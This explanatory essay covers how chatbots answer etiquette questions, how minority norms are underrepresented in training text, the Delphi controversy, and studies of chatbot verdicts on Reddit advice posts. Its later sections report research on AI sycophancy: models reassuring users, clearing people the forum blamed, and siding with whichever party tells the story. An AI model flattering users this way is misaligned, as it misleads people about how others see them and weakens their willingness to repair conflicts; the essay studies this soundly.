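# Asking chatbots about social norms, and how minority communities fare in their training text

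## What is a social norm, and why might written text reveal one?

People now ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about manners, such as whether it is rude to bring a dog to a family dinner or whether anyone would find it odd if a guest came to a wedding alone. The person asking usually wants to know how others would take it, and treats the reply as a report of what most members of a society expect. The reply derives from an enormous quantity of writing, mostly by people who have been to such occasions, so its accuracy depends heavily on how faithfully people write down the rules they live by, and on which people do the writing. Advice columns, novels and web forums are full of the majority's customs, but a religious minority, a subculture or a small town may have written little about its own, and outsiders may have written more about them.

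### A rule that people follow because others do

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an exact definition of a social norm in 2006, in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of the book *The Grammar of Society*. Take a rule of behaviour, a type of situation and a population. The rule is a social norm in that population if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold two beliefs:

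- that enough other members follow the rule (an *empirical expectation*);
- that enough other members think one ought to follow it (a *normative expectation*), and may, for those whom only sanctions move, reward or punish accordingly.

The condition separates norms from habits and moral convictions. We can apply it by asking what a person would do if the two beliefs were false. People brush their teeth whether or not anyone else does, so tooth-brushing is a habit. Someone who would refuse to betray a friend even if everyone else betrayed theirs is acting on a moral rule. In Bicchieri's example of a norm, an employee would like pay to reflect education but will not raise the matter if all the co-workers judge pay by seniority.

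By Bicchieri's strict definition, a social norm must also deal with a conflict of interest, as norms of fairness and reciprocity do. Rules of etiquette mostly count as conventions, like driving on the right, because people want to match one another. Researchers who test chatbots tend to ignore this distinction, which seems reasonable for their purpose. With either kind of rule, a guest who wonders whether to take off his shoes needs to know what people in the house do and what they expect of him.

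Social norms are hard to identify just by watching people. When a norm forbids something, an observer normally sees nothing happen. Strangers in the street do not stare at one another, but they would behave the same way if they were simply not curious. Bicchieri also cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so create a debt. A norm of reciprocity governed much of what they did, yet a visitor might never have seen anyone reciprocate. Finding a norm therefore requires some access to what people expect, and people express expectations largely in words.

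The definition also ties every norm to a population, which may be a nation or a handful of people. Social scientists use the term *reference group* for the people whose conduct and expectations matter to someone deciding whether to follow a norm. Chatbot users often don't mention their reference group when they ask about a norm. For example, "Is it rude to arrive at nine for an eight o'clock dinner?" can't be answered without knowing who is giving the dinner.

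### Four things the question can mean

A person who asks whether something is acceptable may be after any of these:

- what people do;
- what people themselves approve of;
- what people believe that others approve of;
- what is right.

The answers can differ, as they did among landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. In a survey that Bicchieri cites, all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. The first result describes the landlords' own attitude, and the second describes what they believed other landlords' attitude to be. The survey did not record whom they actually rented to, and neither result establishes whether turning a couple away would have been wrong.

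Social psychologists call this sort of mistake *pluralistic ignorance*. People believe that their private attitudes differ from everyone else's when they don't, typically because everyone behaves the same way in public. Each of the Oregon landlords thought that about half of other landlords were less tolerant than they were, but no landlord in the sample was less tolerant than the rest. Such mistakes can keep a rule alive that hardly anyone likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes norms as resting on self-fulfilling expectations, and these can be false at first.

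This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer norms from written text. Most writing that reaches the web is public, and in public people often repeat the view they think others hold. A collection of landlords' newsletters from 1972 might well have recorded the imagined disapproval and missed the actual tolerance. It would then mislead a tenant wondering what reception to expect, though it might help a landlord predict what colleagues would say.

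### How a chatbot comes to have an answer

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first collect *training text*, such as web pages, books, encyclopaedias, forum threads and news. They then train a language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word of a passage (strictly, the next fragment of a word). After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words.

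In human writing, "He answered his phone during the eulogy, and the other mourners" is far more likely to continue with "glared" than with "applauded". A model that predicts text well must give "glared" the higher probability, and must make similar distinctions in thousands of sentences about weddings, lifts and job interviews. Nobody types in a rule about phones at funerals, but the text reflects that rule because it affects what people write.

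The procedure produces a model of text rather than of people. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, a 2025 paper on machine-written fiction, compares a language model with a weather model, which starts from measurements of the atmosphere, whereas a language model starts from people's representations of the world. If novelists describe funerals inaccurately, a model trained on their novels will reproduce the inaccuracies.

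The next stage is *post-training*, in which developers tune the model with example conversations and ratings of its replies until it answers questions like a helpful assistant. The ratings affect judgement as well as tone, since someone has to decide which of two replies about punctuality is better. According to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not disclose exactly what their training text contains, though estimates suggest most of it is American. The paper also says that post-training often relies on North American norms, which can skew the output further in the same direction.

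The *prompt* comes last. It consists of what the user types and any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and the model continues from it. An answer about manners can go wrong because the training text was unbalanced, the raters had their own preferences, or the question didn't specify a group.

### How norms get into writing

Social norms appear in writing mostly when someone breaks them. A guest who behaves as expected gives nobody a reason to write, while one who criticises the food may end up in a letter to an advice columnist, a complaint on a review site or an anecdote that the host tells for years. Each of these records a normative expectation, often with a fair indication of how strongly people hold it. Etiquette guides state rules outright, but they give one author's view of what people ought to do, and that author may be behind the times or trying to improve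 the reader. Fiction shows norms through characters' reactions. When a character lights a cigarette in a nursery and the room goes quiet, the novelist is relying on readers to know why. Forum threads can come closest to a survey, because on some of them dozens of strangers judge the same incident.

Some traces are less direct. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme list constructions that reveal what a writer takes for granted. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "she kept her shoes on, and nobody seemed to mind" would be a strange thing to write about a house where everyone wears shoes indoors. A model that has processed millions of such sentences has had plenty of evidence about rules that no one set out in full.

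How much evidence written text provides about social norms has to be measured. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) take the result in their title as a sign that language is a remarkably rich store of cultural knowledge, at least for the American norms they tested.

### Why the record is skewed

Gordon and Van Durme, though, mainly discuss the errors that arise when a program assumes that things happen as often in life as they appear in text. They call the difference between the two frequencies *reporting bias*, and they measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about fifteen to one. Aeroplane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often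 as motorcycle crashes, in a country that had 83 aeroplane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. An early commonsense system called Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone from that period in its database was famous.

The explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. Everyone knows that people breathe, so writers rarely mention it. Gordon and Van Durme add that writers favour what interests readers, which depends on the genre, so a celebrity magazine and a financial newspaper misrepresent the world in different ways.

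This distorts evidence of some expectations more than others. Those counts are poor evidence of an empirical expectation, since anyone who used them to estimate punctuality would wrongly conclude that people are nearly always late. But they are decent evidence of a normative expectation, because lateness is worth mentioning only where people think one ought to be on time. Text is generally better evidence of what people object to than of what they do. It is weakest where a norm is so secure that nobody breaks it, or where a practice, such as how to behave at a community's gatherings, is so ordinary to insiders that they rarely think to describe it.

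Fiction and film may also distort what text shows about norms. Every model that Strimling and colleagues tested overestimated how acceptable Americans find it to kiss at the movies. Survey respondents rated it 4.57 on a scale from 0 to 9, while the models' estimates ranged from 6.11 to 7.53. The researchers suspect but cannot show that this is because stories often depict couples kissing in cinemas and rarely mention the people sitting behind them.

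Language models partly overcome people's tendency to leave common things unsaid. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models estimate the plausibility of common but unspoken things better than raw counts would allow, because they generalise from related cases. However, the models also tended to overrate very rare things, exaggerating the skew in their training text. That study concerned an earlier generation of models. More recently, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) credits large, purpose-built collections of commonsense statements with overcoming the problem for plain facts in text. It also studies the same bias in the captions from which models learn to interpret images. As the title indicates, more data of the same kind does not fix it there, because people leave out the same things however many of them write.

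### Whose norm does the average describe?

Reporting bias concerns what people write about. A separate distortion comes from who does the writing, and a small piece of arithmetic shows its shape. Suppose that a chatbot asked about "people in general" returns a weighted average over the groups in a society:

estimate = Σ w_g × m_g

Here m_g is the norm of group g, expressed as a rating, and w_g is the group's share of the *text*. The formula for the society's true average is the same, except that it uses each group's share of the *population* instead of w_g.

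In an invented example, 90% of people rate some act 2 out of 9, close to unacceptable, and a minority of 10% rate it 8, close to perfectly fine. The true average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6. If the minority writes only 1% of the text, the estimate is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 8 = 2.06. The table compares this with the estimate if the minority wrote 10% of the text.

| | Minority writes 10% of the text | Minority writes 1% of the text |
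|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2.60 | 2.06 |
| Distance from the society's average (2.6) | 0 | 0.54 |
| Distance from the majority's norm (2) | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Distance from the minority's norm (8) | 5.40 | 5.94 |

The estimate is 0.54 off the national survey's result on a scale nine points long, so a researcher who compares the two may reasonably call it good. But a member of the minority who relies on it among other members will be 5.94 off. The minority's missing text causes little of that second error. If the minority had written its full share, the estimate would still have missed its norm by 5.40, because an average over a divided society describes neither side well. The missing text mostly hides the division, by pulling the estimate almost exactly onto the majority's norm.

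This is an idealisation. No chatbot computes such a sum, post-training shifts the weights in ways outsiders cannot observe, and because of reporting bias, even a group's own writing does not reflect its norm exactly. Most importantly, a model can also answer questions about a named group. A user who asks how Quakers or competitive birdwatchers would react to something is asking for m_g itself. The 5.94 may shrink to very little if the training text contains enough honest writing about that group, but it may not if most of that writing is by outsiders.

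### The first attempts to learn norms from crowds

Before chatbots became common, several research groups tried to teach norms to language models directly, and the argument that followed still frames the subject.

Maxwell Forbes and colleagues built *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of about 292,000 "rules of thumb" for 104,000 everyday situations. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, read short descriptions of the situations and wrote down the rules they thought applied, such as that it is kind to protect the feelings of others. The situations came from the advice column Dear Abby, a collection of very short stories and two sections of the discussion site Reddit. In one of these sections, "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Forbes and colleagues meant the rules to describe people's expectations, from varying and sometimes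 conflicting points of view, and said they did not intend to prescribe behavior.

*Scruples* (2020), by Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi, used the forum's own verdicts. It gathered 32,766 real anecdotes and 626,714 judgements on them, and estimated from each anecdote's tallies how likely a member of the community was to hold each opinion. This shows disagreement that a single label would hide. But the median anecdote had only eight judgements, and eight voters drawn from an evenly divided community will split at least six to two more than a quarter of the time.

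*Delphi*, a system from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, followed in 2021. Liwei Jiang and colleagues pooled earlier datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements, nearly nine in ten of them derived from *Social Chemistry 101*. They trained a language model on this collection to judge any situation a user typed. For example, it labelled "helping a friend" as "it's good" and "helping a friend spread fake news" as "it's bad". On examples not in its training data, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without any training on the task. Jiang and colleagues also put a public demonstration online, which newspapers covered widely.

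Talat, Blix and colleagues criticized Delphi within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which they later revised as *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They did not object to describing what a population thinks, but wrote that a method with that aim should be held to the same standards as surveys and ethnography. They argued that Delphi instead prescribes, whatever its builders call it, because a system that answers "it's wrong" ranks one act below another.

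Talat and colleagues then criticized the averaging of moral judgments. Averaging people's guesses works for the weight of an ox because the ox has a true weight. A moral question has no such independent answer, so a system that returns the average treats the prevailing opinion as correct. They gave the example of hostility towards Roma, which is a majority view in parts of Europe. In their account, a society's ethics changes through argument and dissent, but a dissenter cannot argue with a machine that returns the current average. Disagreement in the data is an ordinary finding when the purpose is to describe a population, but a single system of ethics cannot contain both sides.

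They also found that the Norm Bank mixed several kinds of judgement. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee "if you're Mormon" and gave the same answer about drinking it when pregnant. The first answer is about right as a report of what the Mormon community expects of its members, but if it isn't attributed to anyone, it is hard to tell what kind of judgement it is.

The Delphi team replied in stages. It added disclaimers to the demonstration, including one that "model outputs should not be used for advice for humans". GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* (2021) reported that the team acknowledged Delphi leaned towards the views of heteronormative American lay workers. In July 2022, the same week that Talat and colleagues' paper appeared at a conference, the team revised its own paper to include a section on possible counterarguments. *Investigating machine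 moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the team's position.

In that paper, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts the judgements of American participants and does not deliver moral truth. They trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements on many cases and looking for the pattern in them. Rawls later added that principles of justice must be able to correct the pattern, since a whole population can share a prejudice, and Jiang and colleagues accept the same limit for their system. They tested it on some 8,000 statements that pair a kind of person with a human right, such as the right of poor people to own property. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases overall, but in 6.07% of those concerning a person's economic position, where poor and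 homeless people fared worst. Extra training on crowd-labelled questions, many of them about social identity, lowered the overall figure to 0.7%. They also report cultural errors, such as Delphi calling it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find it offensive. They conclude that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on anyone's daily conduct.

This concedes a good part of the objection, but the reply falls short on the form of the answer. A reader can check a statement like "Most of our annotators called this rude", and can discount it on learning that the annotators were mainly educated white Americans. "It's rude" gives the reader no way to do either, and a disclaimer elsewhere on the page does not change what the sentence means. Chatbots have the same problem, since they can phrase an answer either way.

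### Scoring an estimate against a survey

Later researchers mostly avoided the problem by asking plainly descriptive questions and checking the replies against surveys. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024) instead wrote 12,383 questions modelled on the American school curriculum for *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*. These questions have right answers, as in an exam. This format suits laws and settled customs, but it can't record that people find an act mildly awkward.

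Strimling and colleagues measured social norms with *appropriateness ratings*. In the survey they used, Americans rated how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The designers paired each of 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, giving 555 combinations. Each of 555 participants rated 50 combinations, and each combination received about 40 ratings. The average of those ratings was the measure of the norm. The researchers then asked each chatbot to estimate the average rating that a number of people from the United States would give.

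There is some doubt about what the average measures, because participants gave their own ratings and were not asked to predict anyone else's. Strimling and colleagues argue that a person who calls shouting in church inappropriate is reporting a perceived common standard more than a private taste, so each rating is itself an estimate of the norm. This is convincing for shouting in church, but in something like the Oregon landlords' case it matters a great deal whether a respondent has the common standard or a personal view in mind, and a rating from 0 to 9 does not show which.

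Researchers compare the estimates with the survey in two ways. *Correlation* measures how well the estimates rise and fall with the surveyed averages. It reaches 1 when the two lie exactly on a rising straight line, and researchers often report its square, R², the share of the variation in the survey that the estimates account for. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between estimate and survey, in points on the rating scale. With n combinations, estimates e_i and surveyed averages r_i, it is

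mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ |e_i − r_i|

Correlation and mean absolute error can rank chatbots differently. Suppose four acts have surveyed averages of 2, 4, 6 and 8. A chatbot that estimates 3, 5, 7 and 9 has a correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 1, since it is one point too lenient every time. Another that estimates 2.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 7.5 has a slightly lower correlation, about 0.98, and half the error. Strimling and colleagues found this kind of difference between two OpenAI models. The newer model had the higher correlation, but the older one came closer to the actual figures. A high correlation is needed for choosing the less offensive of two options, while a small error is needed for judging whether an act is acceptable at all.

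Neither measure captures disagreement within the population. A survey average of 2.6 may mean that nearly everyone answered 2 or 3, or that nine people in ten answered 2 and the tenth answered 8. A chatbot that answers 2.6 gets a perfect score in both cases.

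## How do people put such questions to chatbots, and does the wording change the answer?

Strimling and colleagues asked for an average rating, but most users describe what they did, at a dinner for example, and ask whether it was all right. They usually tell their own side at some length. A chatbot can give the same person different answers about the same dinner, depending on how they word the question.

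### Who asks

The most detailed recent figures come from the companies that run the chatbots. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6% of these were requests for personal guidance. Of those requests, 27% concerned health, 26% careers and 12% relationships, so relationship advice made up about 0.7% of all conversations. The study counted only questions about what the user should do, such as "Should I apologise to my host?", and excluded general requests for information or opinions, such as "Is it rude to leave before dessert?"

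OpenAI's researchers reported in 2025 that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. They called this "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. But United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* counted more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and 1.9% of that is nearly 50 million. The personal share may have grown since. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that work-related messages on consumer accounts fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025.

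Surveys of people give much larger numbers than counts of messages. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, cite one survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice, and another in which 30% of teenagers talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". The two kinds of figure are compatible, because someone who asks about a quarrel twice a year and about spreadsheets every day counts as a user in a survey but contributes very few of the relationship messages in a log.

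None of these figures isolates questions about norms. A question about tipping could be counted under travel, relationships or general information. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, sorts messages by broad topic and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing a feeling. Counting questions about norms would require reading the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes 202,590 conversations that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated for research, which might allow such a count. The donors were digitally literate people who did paid online micro-work, and two thirds were men, so even a careful count would describe an unusual group.

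### Asking for a translation

Some people ask chatbots about social norms because they find it hard to tell what others expect, and many autistic adults have described doing so online. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 posts about autism and ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr, written between January 2023 and September 2025. From the first-person accounts, they coded 239 excerpts describing benefits. In the largest group, 86 excerpts (36.0%), users described ChatGPT as a translator between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating. Another 58 (24.3%) were about help with starting and organising tasks, 50 about understanding one's own autism, and 45 about emotional support.

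The 36% is a share of excerpts, not of autistic users who ask for translations. The researchers also could not confirm that a poster was autistic, or that a person had written the post. The collection is better evidence of what autistic users want than of how many of them want it.

Some people paste in a message they have received and ask whether it contains sarcasm or a hidden meaning. Others paste in a blunt draft and ask for a version suitable for the office. One worker wanted to tell a colleague that three messages in a week had got only a vague "later" in reply while users were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note asking the colleague to take the lead on the problem. In Bicchieri's terms, the worker needed to know the normative expectations of a particular reference group, the people in that office, and had trouble inferring them from behaviour alone.

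This is a favourable case for a chatbot in one respect, because office manners are a majority custom that people have written a great deal about. Advice may become stereotyped once a user discloses being autistic, which is a problem with how models portray minorities. The problems that users described have more to do with relying on the translations. Ma and colleagues coded 50 excerpts about risks, of which 16 described losing one's own voice. Autistic people use the word *masking* for the tiring work of suppressing their traits to fit in, and one user who could no longer send an email without ChatGPT's help called this "the ultimate masking". Another 18 excerpts concerned ChatGPT's tendency to confirm whatever a user already feared or believed, and one poster warned that it "is coded to agree with you".

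That warning matters more for people who have few other sources to check. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by JiWoong Jang and others, in which autistic employees relied on software agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to navigate workplace dynamics. Its title begins "It's the only thing I can trust". Someone who uses a chatbot because they find colleagues hard to read will also find it hard to tell when its interpretation of those colleagues is wrong.

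### Three ways to ask about one dinner

Suppose a man left his sister's birthday dinner before the cake, and wonders about it on the way home. He might type:

- "Was I wrong to leave my sister's birthday dinner before the cake?"
- "Is it rude to leave a birthday dinner before the cake?"
- "What would most people here think of a guest who left a birthday dinner before the cake?"

A user who asks "Was I wrong to..." reveals a stake in the answer and tends to give a one-sided account, which invites reassurance. "Is it rude to..." leaves the user out but still calls for a verdict, and a bare "yes" doesn't show whose judgement it is, a fault that Talat and colleagues found in Delphi. "What would most people here think of..." calls for an estimate of other people's reactions, and a survey could in principle prove that estimate wrong.

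Researchers have tested similar changes, such as retelling a story in the third person or swapping yes for no, but mostly not these exact sentences. Applying their results to the birthday dinner therefore takes some inference.

### "Was I wrong to…?"

Researchers usually test chatbots on posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" because each post comes with a human verdict. The forum also supplied material for *Social Chemistry 101* and *Scruples*. Commenters can blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The comment with the most upvotes, after subtracting downvotes, sets the official verdict.

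In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. They chose that period to keep the posts out of the models' training text. Each model had to pick one of the five verdicts and explain it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for systematic disagreement.

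| | Cleared the poster and blamed the other party | Blamed only the poster | Agreement with the forum | Agreement with itself when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 76.4% | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
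| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 found almost exactly as many people blameless as the forum did, but they were often different people, and its agreement with the forum was only 0.34. Claude Haiku nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again, but its agreement with the forum was seldom better than chance, so a chatbot's consistency is no evidence that it is right about what others think.

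One post, which the researchers picked because the models split five ways over it, suggests how a model can miss the point. A woman's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, asked her to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception. The woman refused and told her sister to do it herself, as practice. The top commenter blamed the woman, saying that such practice should be for something like buying a coffee. Most of the models weighed support against independence and attached no importance to what the sister was buying.

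All these models are now several generations old, and most people never used the small open ones. The table is mainly useful for showing that verdicts varied enormously from one chatbot to another.

#### Whose verdict is the forum's?

The forum has 24 million members, and its users skew towards ages 18 to 29, according to Nautilus' *Maybe I Am the Asshole?*. Researchers who catalogued 369,161 of its posts cautioned that their findings may be less representative of societies that put more weight on social obligation, harmony and duty to parents. Cheng and colleagues also expect the forum's verdicts to reflect prevailing American norms. So when a chatbot clears someone the forum blamed, it may be flattering the user, or it may be giving the answer that the user's own family or community would give.

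The verdicts also cover more than social norms. The researchers sorted the posts into six themes: norms, honesty, fairness, harm, feelings, and obligations within relationships. A commenter who blames someone for lying to a spouse is probably expressing a moral conviction. The forum is a decent source on how a stranger under 30 would react to a story, but a much weaker measure of what a user's neighbours expect.

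#### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers first studied it by checking whether a model would agree with false factual claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France." *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to advice, where no fact settles the matter. It borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of *face*, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others, and defined social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. A chatbot can do this by praising the user or by withholding a correction the user needs.

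The eight models tested offered emotional reassurance in 76% of their replies to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, against 22% for human advisers. They accepted the user's framing 90% of the time, against 60% for the humans. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the top comment had blamed the poster, the models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. In one post, a visitor had found no bins in a park and hung bags of rubbish on a branch. Commenters pointed out that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from parks without bins. GPT-4o called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable".

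The same Stanford group (Cheng and colleagues) later tested 11 models, which on average sided with 51% of the posters the forum had blamed. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) tested five models on 847 posts in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* and also found them more lenient than the forum.

These percentages can't separate flattery from ordinary leniency, because a model that was lenient with everyone would also clear many people whom the forum blamed. A cleaner test gives the model each side's version of the same quarrel. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) cites such a result from Cheng's group: given opposing framings, models affirmed conflicting perspectives in nearly half of the forum's cases. In those cases the answer depended on who was asking, so it is no guide to how an onlooker would see the quarrel.

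#### Changing the telling and keeping the facts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment comes closest to testing wording directly. They took 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had a separate model rewrite them in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged the originals and the rewrites, and the researchers counted how often a verdict changed. They also gave the models the posts with different instructions.

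| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same text again) | 8.3% |
| A sentence removed, or a trivial detail added or altered | 7.5% |
| A line added to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| Story retold in the first person, without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Story retold in the third person | 27.3% |
| Model must explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the model's standing instructions | 22.5% |
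| No instruction to judge at all | 55.0% |

Small edits to the wording changed the verdicts no more than asking the same question twice did, but retelling the story from another point of view changed about a quarter of them. When the story moved to the third person, the models less often blamed only the narrator or only the other party, and more often blamed both or neither. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, because then the move should have increased the blame on the narrator. The models seem to take a side more readily, though not always the speaker's, when somebody is speaking to them.

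The rows about instructions exaggerate the effect of instructions compared with the rows above them. They rest on 100 posts that the researchers chose so that each kind of verdict was equally common. This made contested cases more common than they are on the real forum, and those cases change verdict most easily. The paper's conclusion that instructions matter more than anything else is therefore less secure than it appears from the table.

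For the last row, the researchers supplied only the story, with no list of verdicts to choose from. The models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% under the standard instructions, a figure that is high because of the balanced sample. They gave no verdict in about a fifth of cases. The replies mostly offered support and practical suggestions. Another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts. Two humans who did the same sorting agreed on the verdict only 66% of the time, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply implicated the narrator. The drop in blame is too large for sorting errors to explain.

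Most users tell the story and wait for a reply, as the researchers did in that last condition. Forum comparisons that require a model to choose a label probably make chatbots look sterner than they are in ordinary use.

The models blamed the narrator 1.9 percentage points more often when the researchers ended a post with a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here". In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models changed from blaming nobody to blaming him once he asserted his innocence. The models treated a protest of innocence as a bad sign, much as people do, so their sycophancy is not simply agreement with whatever the user claims.

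Four models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall on the balanced sample.

#### What it does to the person asking

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read a dilemma in which the forum had blamed the narrator, followed by a reply that either affirmed the narrator or agreed with the forum. They then answered as if they were the narrator. On a 7-point scale, those who read the affirming reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right and about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves more in the right, by 1.04 points,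 and less willing to repair things, by 0.49 points. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less. Participants rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Both experiments compared one chatbot with another, so they show that a flattering adviser leaves people less inclined to apologise than a frank one does, but not whether either is worse than having no adviser. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points this out and supplies the missing comparison, though for different decisions. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten economic choices, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They said which way they leaned, and then either talked to a chatbot or did not. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic and raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in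 opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they had talked to nobody. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted the opposite.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still take in the information in the replies. That is plausible for investing, where a chatbot can supply information the user doesn't have. In a family quarrel, nearly all the information comes from the user, so a user who discounts the flattery may learn little from the reply. The result is good evidence that sycophantic advice doesn't always harden people's views, but it doesn't overturn the finding about apologies.

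The two papers' findings also seem to conflict on whether users like flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than normal. But Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial ones with a less sycophantic one. Both results would follow if people like roughly the amount of flattery they already get.

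#### Are newer models better?

The models in the Cheng group's comparisons and in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have worked on the problem since. Anthropic's researchers, using an automatic classifier, found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations they sampled in spring 2026, but in 25% of those about relationships. When it was sycophantic, Claude commonly agreed that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness, a mistake about norms as much as about feelings. Users pushed back more often in conversations about relationships, and the rate of sycophancy was 18% where users pushed back and 9% where they did not.

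Anthropic then trained its next models on invented conversations of this kind and tested them by having them continue real conversations in which an older model had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 gave in about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user had asked whether some texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts themselves were not clingy, though the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is close to an ideal answer to a question about norms because it separates how the messages would look to a reader from how the sender felt. The grading was automated, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training alone caused the improvement.

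Later releases continue the trend on the company's own tests. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. That audit looks for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology, and a model could avoid all three while still quietly accepting one side of a story. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

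### "Is it rude to…?"

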